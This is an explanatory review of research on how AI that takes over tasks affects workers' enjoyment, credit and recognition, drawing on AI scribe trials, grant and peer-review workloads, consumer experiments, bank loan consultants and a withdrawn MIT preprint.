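Ranjit and colleagues looked at workers' answers to 33 questions about what each task meant to them, such as whether it made them happy or gave them freedom. To cover more of the economy, they had the language model GPT-4o imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They then compared 3,179 computer-based tasks with high AI exposure to 2,349 with lower exposure, using an index based on AI patents to measure exposure.

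The exposed tasks, such as an art director working out a basic layout, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. The researchers warn of "mass demoralization", in which people keep their jobs but lose the sense that the work is meaningful and their own.

The language model's ratings may partly reflect stereotypes about which jobs are creative or fun, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the human ratings. Six of the seven differences remained, including those for happiness and freedom. The difference in creativity did not, so the evidence that AI threatens creative tasks in particular is weaker. The patent index is also an indirect measure, because employers may not use a patented tool.

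The two studies' results seem to conflict. If AI mostly threatens tasks that workers enjoy and want to keep, its capabilities should correlate negatively with workers' desire for automation, but Shao and colleagues found a small positive correlation. Both results can be true because Shao and colleagues measured AI's capabilities by asking experts rather than counting patents, and because enjoyment only weakly predicts whether workers want a task automated. Together, the studies are good evidence that AI is not confined to drudgery, but not that it mainly takes the best parts of people's jobs.

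Economic incentives could still push AI in that direction. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who care about producing something useful and about the difference their own performance makes. An AI that can do the task takes away that difference, even if nobody uses it. When wages can adjust, the employer then has to pay more to fill the job.

Suppose a designer accepts a salary of $70,000 because she likes that her performance makes a difference, and would want $85,000 if it didn't. Once an AI can do her work equally well, hiring a designer costs $85,000, so the AI's developer can charge up to that amount. If a clerk also earns $70,000 but gets no such satisfaction from the job, the developer can charge at most $70,000 for an AI that replaces the clerk. The developer can therefore earn more by automating the designer's work, even though the designer loses more than the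 clerk. This argument is theoretical and doesn't show that developers choose their products this way.

### Poor performance and moral objections

If workers resist AI mainly because they think it does the job badly, their resistance should fade as AI improves. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tested this idea on the general public by surveying 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, with each person rating ten (*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, Harvard Business School AI Institute).

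According to Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, participants first said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should fully automate an occupation's core tasks. They then answered again while imagining an AI that outperformed people at those tasks and cost much less. Most participants supported automation for 30.0% of occupations in the first case and 58.3% in the second. Much of the public's opposition to AI doing core tasks therefore depends on how well it does them and how much it costs.

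Friis and Riley also measured whether people found it morally wrong to use AI in each occupation, however well it performed. People clearly did for about 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Moral objections may explain why better AI did not persuade people to accept automation in these occupations, but the measure partly overlaps with the result it would explain. One of its statements was that the job "should remain off-limits to machines" however advanced AI becomes, and anyone who agrees with that already opposes automation by a better AI.

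Moral objections also can't be the whole explanation. Even with the better AI, about 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation, far more than the 12% that people clearly found morally off-limits. People may have worried about unemployment, or doubted that such an AI could exist.

Friis and Riley did not ask people about their own jobs, which is the main limitation of using their findings to judge the popular claim. Someone who supports automating transportation planning might get better bus routes without losing anything, while a transportation planner could lose a career. In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, Riley warns that people may be less comfortable once automation starts.

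In their own research, Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which of their tasks they would and would not give to generative AI. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". This fits the idea that people protect the part of the job they define themselves by.

A marketing professional would use AI for infographics but not for pictures of products for sale, because customers need to trust what they see. He could hold this view even if he hated product photography. Some resistance is therefore about what workers owe to other people, not whether they enjoy a task or whether it is core to their role.

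### Wishes and experience

Workers' wishes are also a poor guide to their use of AI. Shao and colleagues compared workers' desire for automation with use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation, on average, accounted for only 1.26% of the chatbot's use. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those occupations. Also, workers who want an AI to schedule appointments or file documents may get little help from a chatbot that can only give advice.

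A deeper problem is that workers have to predict what their job will be like after AI takes those tasks. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) cites workshops in which 54 knowledge workers from seven industries often expected generative AI to do menial work while people reviewed the results. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people who already worked with AI or other automated decision systems in healthcare, finance and management, and found that the division of labor was often different from what the workshop participants expected.

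The doctors interviewed had an arrangement close to what the workshop participants expected. The software flagged possible problems or suggested diagnoses, and the doctor made the final decision. In finance, however, automated systems had taken over approving or rejecting loans, and bankers had to explain the decisions to customers and were still accountable for the results.

Processing loan applications was one of the most pointless tasks in the study by Ghia and colleagues. A loan officer might rate their desire to automate it as 5, imagining more time to advise customers. But they may regret the change if they instead spend that time defending rejections they did not choose and cannot explain.

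## When AI takes the unwanted share of a job

Writing up patient visits is a good test of whether knowledge workers welcome AI that takes tasks they dislike, because thousands of doctors have already handed much of this task to AI. They don't have to guess how it will change their job, as people surveyed about a future tool do. The task is also large. Doctors in the United States spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of how the Cleveland Clinic introduced the software, attributes its rapid spread largely to demand from clinicians who wanted relief.

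### From a conversation to a signed note

Without help, doctors type their notes during the visit or write them later from memory and shorthand. An AI scribe is software that records the conversation and drafts the note. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the doctor asks everyone in the room for consent and starts the recording on a smartphone. Speech recognition and a language model turn the recording into a draft, which appears in the patient's electronic record soon after the recording ends. The doctor then reviews, edits and signs it.

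Doctors therefore check notes instead of writing them. This is usually quicker, but omissions are harder to notice than wrong words because the doctor has to remember what the patient said.

### Three randomized trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month randomized trial with 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. A third of the doctors got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third got Nabla, a rival AI scribe, and the rest wrote notes as usual. Doctors with a scribe used it in only about 30% of their visits.

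*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) followed 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin for 24 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to get an AI scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, so they could compare those who had one with those still waiting. Participants had to be willing to use the software, and median use was 71%.

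In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteer clinicians at Duke University try two ambient scribes in turn. The trial shows which scribe they preferred, but it had no group without one.

| Trial | Measured time on notes | What clinicians reported |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 9.5% less than without a scribe | Well-being score 2.69 points better, on a scale from 10 to 50 |
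| UCLA, DAX Copilot | No significant change | Well-being score 2.83 points better |
| Wisconsin | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | Burnout score 20% lower |
| Duke | 3 minutes a day less with one product than with the other | Less burnout with both products |

The time savings were small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors with the AI scribe Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds. The difference is 23 seconds per note, which would save a doctor with 20 patients a day less than 8 minutes. The saving per use may have been more than a minute, since these averages include the many visits in which doctors didn't use Nabla.

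Doctors at UCLA reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild patient safety event. But when professional coders in Wisconsin checked how well notes supported the diagnoses on the final bill, they gave notes made with AI 6.87 out of 10 and notes written by people 5.94.

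Clinicians knew whether they had an AI scribe, so enthusiasm for a new tool may have led them to report less burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence on AI scribes and burnout as limited, partly because results vary so widely between studies that a hospital introducing a scribe might see no improvement. It rates the certainty of the evidence on time savings as low.

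### Relief without much time saved

Extra free time does not seem to explain why doctors at UCLA felt better. Nabla saved its users time while DAX Copilot saved no measurable time, yet DAX Copilot's users improved slightly more on well-being, task load and exhaustion. The differences between the products were too small to mean much.

The UCSF study compared doctors' impressions with the time logged by the record system. Of the 252 doctors who answered a survey, 86.5% thought the scribe had reduced their time on documentation. Average time on notes fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, but the doctors who reported the largest reductions were not reliably the ones whose logged time had fallen most. A doctor whose logged time had not changed had a predicted 31% chance of reporting that the scribe "significantly" reduced it.

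A likely explanation is that the scribe spares doctors the effort of remembering each conversation until they can write it down, which may feel like saving time even when it doesn't. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, similarly considers the time savings too modest to fully explain the fall in burnout found in other studies. In the earlier model's terms, the scribe may do more to make the hours spent on notes less unpleasant (a higher e) than to reduce their number (h).

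Clinicians' behavior mostly supports their answers. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten participants after the Wisconsin trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the scribe. But the trial had excluded people unwilling to use it, so its participants were probably more favorable than most. Use was lower in the five US health systems that Rotenstein and colleagues studied. Only 577 of the 1,357 clinicians whose use was known there used the scribe in at least half of their visits.

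Doctors have welcomed AI that takes over a task they dislike. They asked for help with writing notes, and those who got it generally felt better. Some still write many of their own notes, perhaps because they find writing them quicker for simple visits or do not trust the AI's drafts.

### Where the freed time went

The most common reason workers gave Shao and colleagues for wanting automation was to free time for higher-value work. Rotenstein and colleagues' study gives some idea of whether AI scribes did this for doctors. It compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not, before and after the scribes were introduced. Clinicians mostly chose whether to have one, so differences between the groups may have affected the results.

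Access to an AI scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled hours with patients. Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, so clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other computer work. The researchers suggest this work could have included checking notes for accuracy, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results, but they did not measure these activities.

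Clinicians with a scribe spent some of the saved time on additional appointments, seeing 0.49 more patients a week. For someone with 16 scheduled hours a week and half-hour visits, the scribe would save 32 minutes and the extra visits would take about 15. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found a larger increase of 0.80 visits a week at UCSF. UCSF was also one of the five health systems, so the two results are not independent.

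Little of the saved time seems to have gone to rest. Rotenstein and colleagues found no significant change in computer work outside scheduled hours, and Chowdhury and colleagues found it largely unaffected. Afshar and Baumann first measured a drop of 30 minutes a day, but after they excluded the most extreme 3% of observations, the drop shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

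Patients may have received more attention even where they did not get more time. The Wisconsin researchers invited 856 patients and interviewed 20, who described their clinicians as more present and clearer in their explanations. Because so few of those invited were interviewed, these 20 may have been unusually favorable.

So far, employers have mostly not filled the time AI frees with other work, unlike the department head in the earlier example who gave the mathematician committee work. None of the five health systems made clinicians book more patients in return for a scribe. But even one extra half-hour visit a day would more than use up the 16 minutes the scribe saves.

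Hospitals also have a financial reason to change the software's purpose. Holmgren and colleagues estimate that each doctor with an AI scribe brings in $3,044 more a year, from more visits and slightly higher billing per visit. A policy brief on AI scribes and medical billing argues that the business case for scribes increasingly depends on revenue from more intensive coding of diagnoses and treatments. Doctors who welcomed the software as relief from paperwork might like it less if it started prompting them to document more to increase billing.

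### When the unwanted task is someone else's job

Before AI, some doctors avoided note-taking by having another person do it. Human scribes listen to the visit, in person or remotely, and write the note as it happens. About 15% of UCSF's outpatient doctors had a scribe. Medical transcriptionists turn doctors' recorded dictation into formal reports. Documentation is the core of both jobs.

AI can replace this work directly. When Wisconsin's health system expanded AI scribes from the trial to 556 clinicians, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. In The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va. Health cuts scribe hours as AI documentation tools expand* (2026), undergraduate scribes at the University of Virginia said that a new emergency department schedule had reduced or eliminated some of their shifts from September 15, 2026.

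The human scribes may not have been worse at the job than AI. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a program in which human scribes reduced documentation time by 36% in two emergency departments, much more than AI scribes did at UCLA. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison. Cost probably explains much of the switch to AI.

Official statistics include transcriptionists but have no separate category for scribes. Fortune (2015) reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of transcriptionists to grow from 84,000 in 2012 to 90,500 in 2022. By 2025 there were only 42,000, according to the bureau's *Medical Transcriptionists*. The bureau projects a further 4% decline by 2035, but its earlier forecast was far off, so this one should also be treated with caution.

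AI scribes cannot have caused most of this decline, because hospitals only began to adopt them widely around 2023. The bureau attributes the decline to earlier advances in speech recognition and to newer language technology, which let doctors document visits as they happen and let each transcriptionist do more. Many of the remaining transcriptionists now correct drafts that software produced. Transcriptionists' median pay in 2025 was $40,410, compared with $50,980 for all US workers.

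The popular claim implies that doctors will welcome the same software that scribes and transcriptionists resist, because it takes over a task that doctors dislike but that is the core of the other two jobs. Survey results will therefore depend on whom researchers ask. A hospital that surveys only its doctors will find that AI has taken over drudgery, because the sample leaves out the people who did that work for a living and who may no longer work there.

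### Administration in research

For scientists, the equivalent of clinical notes is the paperwork for funded research. In 2018, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US research institutions and federal agencies that tries to reduce this paperwork, surveyed lead researchers on federally funded projects. The researchers estimated that 44% of their time for these projects went on meeting requirements, such as preparing proposals and reports, instead of on active research. Researchers surveyed in 2005 and 2012 estimated 42%. These percentages cover only time on funded projects, not the whole working week.

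For some of this work, AI could help scientists much as it has helped doctors. If one laboratory finishes its progress report in half the time, no other laboratory is worse off. Grant applications are different because researchers compete for limited money.

Suppose 500 researchers compete for 100 grants. Each spends 40 hours writing one application. Every application needs three 4-hour reviews, and the researchers share the reviewing equally, so each spends 12 hours on it. Then AI halves the time needed to write an application.

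| | Hours writing | Hours reviewing | Total hours | Expected grants per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application each, without AI | 40 | 12 | 52 | 0.2 |
| One application each, with AI | 20 | 12 | 32 | 0.2 |
| Two applications each, with AI | 40 | 24 | 64 | 0.2 |

If everyone still sent one application, each researcher would save 20 hours. But a researcher who sent two while the others sent one could expect almost 0.4 grants, so everyone has a reason to send a second. When they all do, an application's chance of success falls from 20% to 10%. Nobody can expect more money than before, and each researcher spends 12 hours more on the whole process than without AI.

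AI may also make applications harder to judge. A clear, well-organized proposal used to be some evidence that its author had thought carefully about the project. That evidence is weaker once anyone can produce such a proposal in an afternoon, so reviewers have to look harder for the differences that matter.

A cap on applications can preserve the benefit. In the example, a limit of one application each would keep everyone in the second row of the table. In July 2025, after one lead researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, announced a limit of six a year for each lead researcher, starting September 25. The NIH also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own original ideas.

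The limit of six applications a year is generous, and the NIH noted that relatively few researchers submitted more than that. It stops individuals from submitting very large numbers of applications, but it would not stop a typical researcher from going from two a year to four. The rule against AI-developed applications could slow such growth, but it is harder to enforce than a numerical limit because the NIH has to judge how an application was written.

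### AI-written reviews

Reviewers could respond to the extra work by handing it to AI as well. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that some reviewers used AI to get through a chore. In November 2025, the detection company Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, as fully AI-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, so these figures may be inaccurate. They also may not apply to other fields, because AI researchers probably use AI more than other scientists do.

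Using AI to write reviews can also affect which papers are accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona et al., 2024) compared similar papers submitted to the same conference in 2024. Borderline papers that received a review written with AI help were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those that did not.

A reviewer who dislikes reviewing may be glad to hand it to AI, but authors and funders rely on the result. If researchers use AI to write grant applications and reviewers use AI to judge them, both avoid a tedious task, but less human judgment goes into deciding which science gets funded. Funders may not want that, even if every applicant and reviewer finds it convenient.

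Journals face a similar problem, because AI makes papers quicker to write but does not give editors more time or more reviewers. Strain on reviewing was one of the most widely shared concerns among the young mathematicians surveyed by Brandenberger and colleagues, whatever their general view of AI. One respondent worried that a job would soon require dozens of papers "cranked out by people that don't fully understand them". If hiring committees raise their expectations, quicker writing will not give researchers more free time.

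### Tedious work as training

A task that bores an experienced worker can be useful to a beginner. One of the young mathematicians surveyed got their first paper by doing "simple but tedious" computations for an older graduate student, which extended one of his results to a more general case. This younger student learned a lot from the project and gained a mentor for the rest of their PhD. The respondent thinks AI could do those computations without difficulty, but wants mathematicians to keep giving such projects to PhD students.

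Part of the value came from the older student needing help with his computations, because he had to explain the problem and take an interest in how the work was going. If AI could do the computations in an afternoon, explaining the problem to a beginner would take longer than having AI solve it, and he would be teaching only as a favor. AI would save him time, but the younger student would lose a project, a publication and perhaps a mentor.

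This is one person's recollection, and plenty of dull work teaches nothing. AI might also let beginners skip routine computations and start on more interesting problems sooner. Supervisors could set exercises that teach what students used to learn from tedious work, but an exercise with a known answer does not lead to a publication or give a senior colleague a reason to care about the result.

Medicine may face the same problem. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, documentation time fell by 94 minutes per 8 scheduled hours for resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) with AI scribes, compared with 16 minutes for clinicians overall, although only 37 residents had a scribe. But the researchers call documentation critical for learning and say that the effect of AI scribes on residents' training is unknown. To write a note, a resident has to decide which of the patient's symptoms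 matter and how they fit together. A resident who corrects an AI draft instead may get less practice at this, or may learn from seeing how the software organized the case.

Human scribes can also lose a form of training. A manager at a scribe staffing agency told Fortune that the agency mainly hired people preparing for medical, nursing or physician assistant school, who worked about 20 hours a week. The job let them spend time around doctors and patients before they started school.

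The claim that knowledge workers welcome AI that takes tasks they dislike is therefore more reliable as a description of experienced workers than as a guide to what is good for their profession. A senior doctor or mathematician can be right to welcome AI that takes over a tedious task, even if it leaves fewer people able to replace them later. A survey of those workers would miss this harm, because the people who would have learned from the task may not have entered the profession yet.

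## What people lose when AI does the central task

Doctors gave AI a task that most of them were glad to be rid of. The popular claim also predicts that people will mind when AI takes the central task of their job, even if their pay stays the same. In the earlier example, the researcher who lost the research problem to AI was $672 a week worse off without any pay cut. That loss can include at least three things: the activity itself, self-credit and recognition.

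The activity is the work of solving the problem, which some people enjoy for its own sake. Self-credit is a person's sense of having caused the result. Recognition is the respect, trust and status that others give them for it.

When AI does the central task, people often lose three things together: doing the work, being able to take full credit for it, and being praised for it. But they don't always lose all three. A cyclist who fits a battery to a bicycle still pedals but can't take full credit for the speed. A ghostwriter knows they wrote the book, but readers praise someone else. A manager who signs a report that AI wrote may be praised for it without having done the work.

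The losses also have different remedies. A researcher who misses doing research might be content to work on problems that AI has already solved, the way people do crosswords. One who misses being able to credit themselves would want their work to affect the result, and one who misses recognition would need colleagues to notice that it did.

### The activity itself

To isolate enjoyment, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to imagine being managers and assign projects to a human worker or an AI. Participants saw how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with the task they would otherwise do, which corresponds to e − r in the earlier model.

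In the first experiment, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment, on a scale that went up to 100, to offset one point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the person had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than the alternative to cancel out that advantage. Managers gave more weight to sparing people work they disliked than to letting them keep work they liked. They would give up about 10 points of accuracy to spare someone a project rated 30 points worse than the alternative, but only about 7 to let someone keep a project rated 30 points better.

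The second experiment varied the importance of the project. It took about 3 points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy in low-stakes projects and 6 in high-stakes ones. By this standard, enjoying a task is a weaker reason to keep doing it when the stakes are higher, as in surgery compared with drawing party invitations.

These managers made imaginary choices for someone else, so their answers show that people take a worker's lost enjoyment into account, but not how large the loss feels to the worker. AI managers might give it less weight. When Collins and colleagues gave 21 language models the same choices, 11 weighted accuracy so heavily in high-stakes projects that enjoyment could hardly ever outweigh it.

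Experiments in which people actually hand over work complicate the picture. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes one in which Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management to do a writing task like those in their jobs. Some wrote it themselves, some worked with AI, and others copied and pasted the AI's text. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

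After the first task, people who had copied AI output reported nearly 20% less ownership of the text than people who had written unaided, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. But they rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher. People who had worked on the text with AI felt much the same as those who had written unaided.

The relief did not last, and after the second task the people who had copied were 21% less satisfied with their results than those who had written unaided both times. Tiredness probably does not explain the difference, because both groups had done two tasks.

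Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in four earlier experiments with about 3,500 participants, whose tasks included writing a Facebook post (Fortune, 2025). When people returned to unaided work after using generative AI, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) was 11% lower and their boredom 20% higher. On a seven-point scale, an 11% fall would lower a rating of 5 to about 4.5.

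These results suggest that AI can reduce people's enjoyment of the tasks they still do themselves. A researcher who lets AI solve half of a problem might find the other half duller. But the experiments measured people's feelings shortly after they used AI, and the effect could fade. Workplace emails and social media posts are also a poor test of how people feel when they lose an activity they love.

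### Self-credit

Some of the best evidence on people's desire to take credit for what they do comes from studies of consumers. *Man Versus Machine* (Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni, 2018) reports six studies of products that automate part of a hobby or everyday activity. The researchers predicted that people who identify with an activity would resist a product that stops them from crediting the result to their own skill.

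In a study of real purchases, researchers asked people in the United States how strongly they identified as drivers, then asked 150 of them about their cars two to six months later. All 150 knew how to drive a manual, had chosen their car themselves and had bought it new. The more strongly people identified as drivers, the more likely they were to own a manual, even after the researchers accounted for driving skill and for beliefs about which kind of car worked better.

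In other studies, the researchers randomly assigned some people to think of an activity as part of who they were. The table compares their choices with those of a control group. The bread machine bakes the whole loaf, while the dough mixer only kneads the dough.

| Automated product | Identity group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Free battery for a bicycle | 66% accepted it | 78% accepted it |
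| Fishing rod that sets the hook by itself | 45% chose it | 61% chose it |
| Bread machine | Willingness to borrow: 0.12 (scale from −3 to 3) | 1.52 |
| Dough mixer | Willingness to borrow: 1.08 | 1.25 |

The would-be bakers' responses fit the popular claim about workers. They were much less willing than the control group to borrow a machine that did all the baking, but about as willing as the control group to borrow one that did only a less skilled step.

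Resistance also depended on why people were doing the activity. When people imagined being keen cyclists, 57% accepted a free battery for a bicycle they rode on weekends, and 80% accepted one for a bicycle they rode to work. Some researchers, such as the mathematician who mainly wanted to know the answers, may resemble the commuters.

A third condition was whether people could still use their skills. Students who saw cooking as central to their identity disliked a machine advertised as doing everything at the touch of a button. When the advertisement instead stressed that cooks could use their own recipes and control the settings, people who identified with cooking no longer liked the machine less than others did. But those who identified most strongly still preferred ordinary pans and knives.

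Lost recognition is unlikely to explain these results, because Leung and colleagues found resistance even when people chose anonymously. Lost enjoyment is harder to rule out. In the fishing study, the researchers estimated how much of the difference between groups came from wanting credit for the catch and how much from expecting the automatic rod to be less fun. The two estimates were almost the same size (−0.30 for credit and −0.32 for enjoyment), but the enjoyment estimate was less precise, and only the credit estimate was statistically significant. Enjoyment may therefore have mattered as much as credit.

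An experiment with a work task also found that people felt less ownership of an article when AI wrote the first draft. Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Spark and the System*, asked 400 people in the United Kingdom to write a short article as if they were journalists. Half wrote a draft themselves and could use AI to improve it. The others gave the AI a title and some keywords, then edited its draft. People who wrote their own draft rated their ownership of the article at 5.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.97 for those who edited the AI's.

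The researchers also measured role identity, a person's sense of who they are based on their work. For example, they asked whether participants had found themselves thinking like a journalist. Role identity averaged 5.14 for those who wrote the draft and 4.37 for those who edited one. Differences in ownership statistically accounted for the whole gap. However, both questionnaires ask about pride, one in the article and the other in being a journalist, so some of this link may come from the wording.

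Half of the participants wrote about a shortage of teachers and half about pineapple on pizza. Zwingmann and colleagues expected people to mind losing authorship more when the topic was important, but the effect was about the same for both. People may want credit even for trivial work. The topics may also have been too similar in importance to make a difference, since participants rated the task's meaningfulness 5.11 on average when writing about the teacher shortage and 4.61 when writing about pizza.

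How much credit people give themselves for a piece of writing may depend more on having the idea than on writing the sentences. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT the next. On the second day, one group let the AI do everything and could only accept or reject its work. A second group came up with the idea and outline before the AI wrote and edited the story. A third worked with the AI throughout.

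All three groups took about the same time. Those who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied with the collaboration and expressed less pride in their stories than the other two groups, whose pride did not differ reliably. The second group had handed over most of the writing, so doing less of it did not seem to reduce their pride much as long as the idea was their own.

But raters also gave somewhat lower marks to stories from the group that only approved, so these students might have been less proud simply because their stories were worse. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, and a current model would probably write better stories. If people felt no prouder of a better story, that would be stronger evidence that they wanted credit rather than a good result.

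Public credit does not seem to make up for losing the sense that the work is one's own. *The convergence paradox* (2026) cites experiments on a "ghostwriter effect", in which people felt less ownership of text they produced with AI even when they formally claimed to be its author. Their sense of ownership returned only as they contributed more to the work themselves.

### Recognition and the loan consultants

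Recognition is difficult to study in a short experiment, because a professional reputation takes years to build. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a large bank where consultants used to decide who got a loan. In 2017, an AI system took over these decisions for private loans of up to $100,000. Consultants then typed in a customer's details and passed on the system's decision, which they could not change. The bank's staff did not know exactly how the system made its decisions.

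The researchers interviewed 39 loan consultants, along with managers and people at the company that supplied the system. Consultants who used to make lending decisions were mostly unhappy. They had seen themselves as problem solvers who helped families buy homes. One had liked the job because it felt like being a mayor or pastor whom people could always ask for advice. Now many felt like data entry assistants, and one complained that "anyone can do that". Another said loan consultants were "less respected than before".

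Other consultants had moved from jobs such as front-desk work or were new to the bank. Most lacked the expertise to make lending decisions, so they could do the job only because the AI made those decisions. They had the same duties and job description as the experienced consultants but saw the system as an opportunity. One was pleased that "you can't actually make mistakes". Another preferred having the system reject a loan because it avoided a long argument with the customer.

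Both groups did the same work, so the duties alone cannot explain their different reactions. The experienced consultants were comparing the job with one in which they made the decisions, while many of the newcomers were comparing it with the front desk. The experienced consultants also felt a loss of status when the newcomers were promoted, because being a loan consultant no longer showed special expertise. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts such an influx of less expert people.

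Fear of dismissal probably mattered less than it would elsewhere, because the bank was short of qualified consultants and preferred to keep its existing employees, even those it no longer needed in their old jobs. But the experienced consultants lost the activity, self-credit and recognition together, and they may also have worried about their future pay. The interviews can't show how much each loss contributed, so they are weaker evidence about recognition than the consumer experiments are about self-credit.

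Some experienced consultants entered false information to get a loan approved, for example by changing how long a customer had lived in Germany from one year to two. They seem to have wanted some influence over the decision. They could hardly have done it to impress their managers, because they had to hide it from the bank. Others defended their standing more openly, by stressing that they could answer complicated questions that their new colleagues could not.

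The case also shows why it matters how researchers describe a task. At the bank, AI took over deciding whom to lend to, which experienced consultants valued, and left them to enter the data. Workers in the survey by Ghia and colleagues called processing loan applications pointless, but the survey did not separate lending decisions from data entry.

People can also lose recognition while keeping the same job title. Ranjit and colleagues warn that as AI produces more of the early work, people's contributions may become rushed and hard to recognize. An editor who turns a poor AI draft into a good article may get little credit, because readers never see the draft.

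### The withdrawn study of materials scientists

For about six months, there seemed to be much stronger evidence that scientists suffer when AI takes the core of their role. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a company that had introduced an AI tool in stages to more than 1,000 researchers looking for new materials.

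According to the preprint, AI took over much of the idea generation, and researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, but 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* reported that Toner-Rodgers attributed the drop in satisfaction to losing the most creative part of the job. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited the preprint.

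In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself. MIT asked for the preprint to be withdrawn but kept the details of its review confidential. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists acknowledged in a footnote to the preprint, said that nobody should rely on the findings.

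The preprint's findings therefore cannot be used as evidence. This includes its 82% figure, even as a rough estimate, and the complaints it attributed to individual scientists. The many articles and reports that repeated its findings add no support because they all depend on the same data. Quanta Magazine has added a warning to its article and marked every reference to the preprint with an asterisk.

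Explanations of the result have to be discarded too. In that article, the computer scientist Jennifer Listgarten suggested that the materials scientists were unhappy because they had lost autonomy and become more like technicians. This may well happen to some scientists, but she was explaining a finding that nobody has reason to believe.

MIT's statement leaves open whether scientists are happy to lose idea generation. Without the preprint, the evidence for the three losses comes mainly from consumer experiments, short writing tasks and interviews at one bank. None of these measured how scientists felt before and after AI took over the core of their role.

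In the same article, Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, gives a more positive account of a field that did change greatly. He thinks satisfaction is "way up" since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold began predicting the shapes of proteins. He can now start sooner on the harder question of how a protein works. Unlike the preprint, his account provides some evidence, though it is weak because it is one scientist's impression.

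### From short experiments to careers

People invest more in a career than participants invested in these experiments. Participants in the study by Zwingmann and colleagues took a median of 11 minutes to complete it and did not have to be journalists. Someone who has trained for ten years to write investigative articles might lose much more self-credit when AI drafts one. The experiments also recruited people who had not chosen the activity as a career and probably cared about it less than professionals do.

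The people most attached to their jobs may not always suffer most. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) found that using AI for a task made it feel less meaningful to the 408 participants and lowered their sense of ownership, but the effects were weaker among people who were satisfied with their jobs. Perhaps one task matters less to someone who finds meaning in many others. If so, AI that took over most of these people's work could still hurt them badly.

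Some evidence from employees suggests that AI makes work better. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (2026) links working with AI to more meaningful work, greater confidence in one's creativity and more engagement. This need not conflict with the experiments, because employees who work with AI may still do the central task themselves. In the experiment that Penn State describes, the losses appeared when people copied the AI's text, but not when they worked on the text with the AI.

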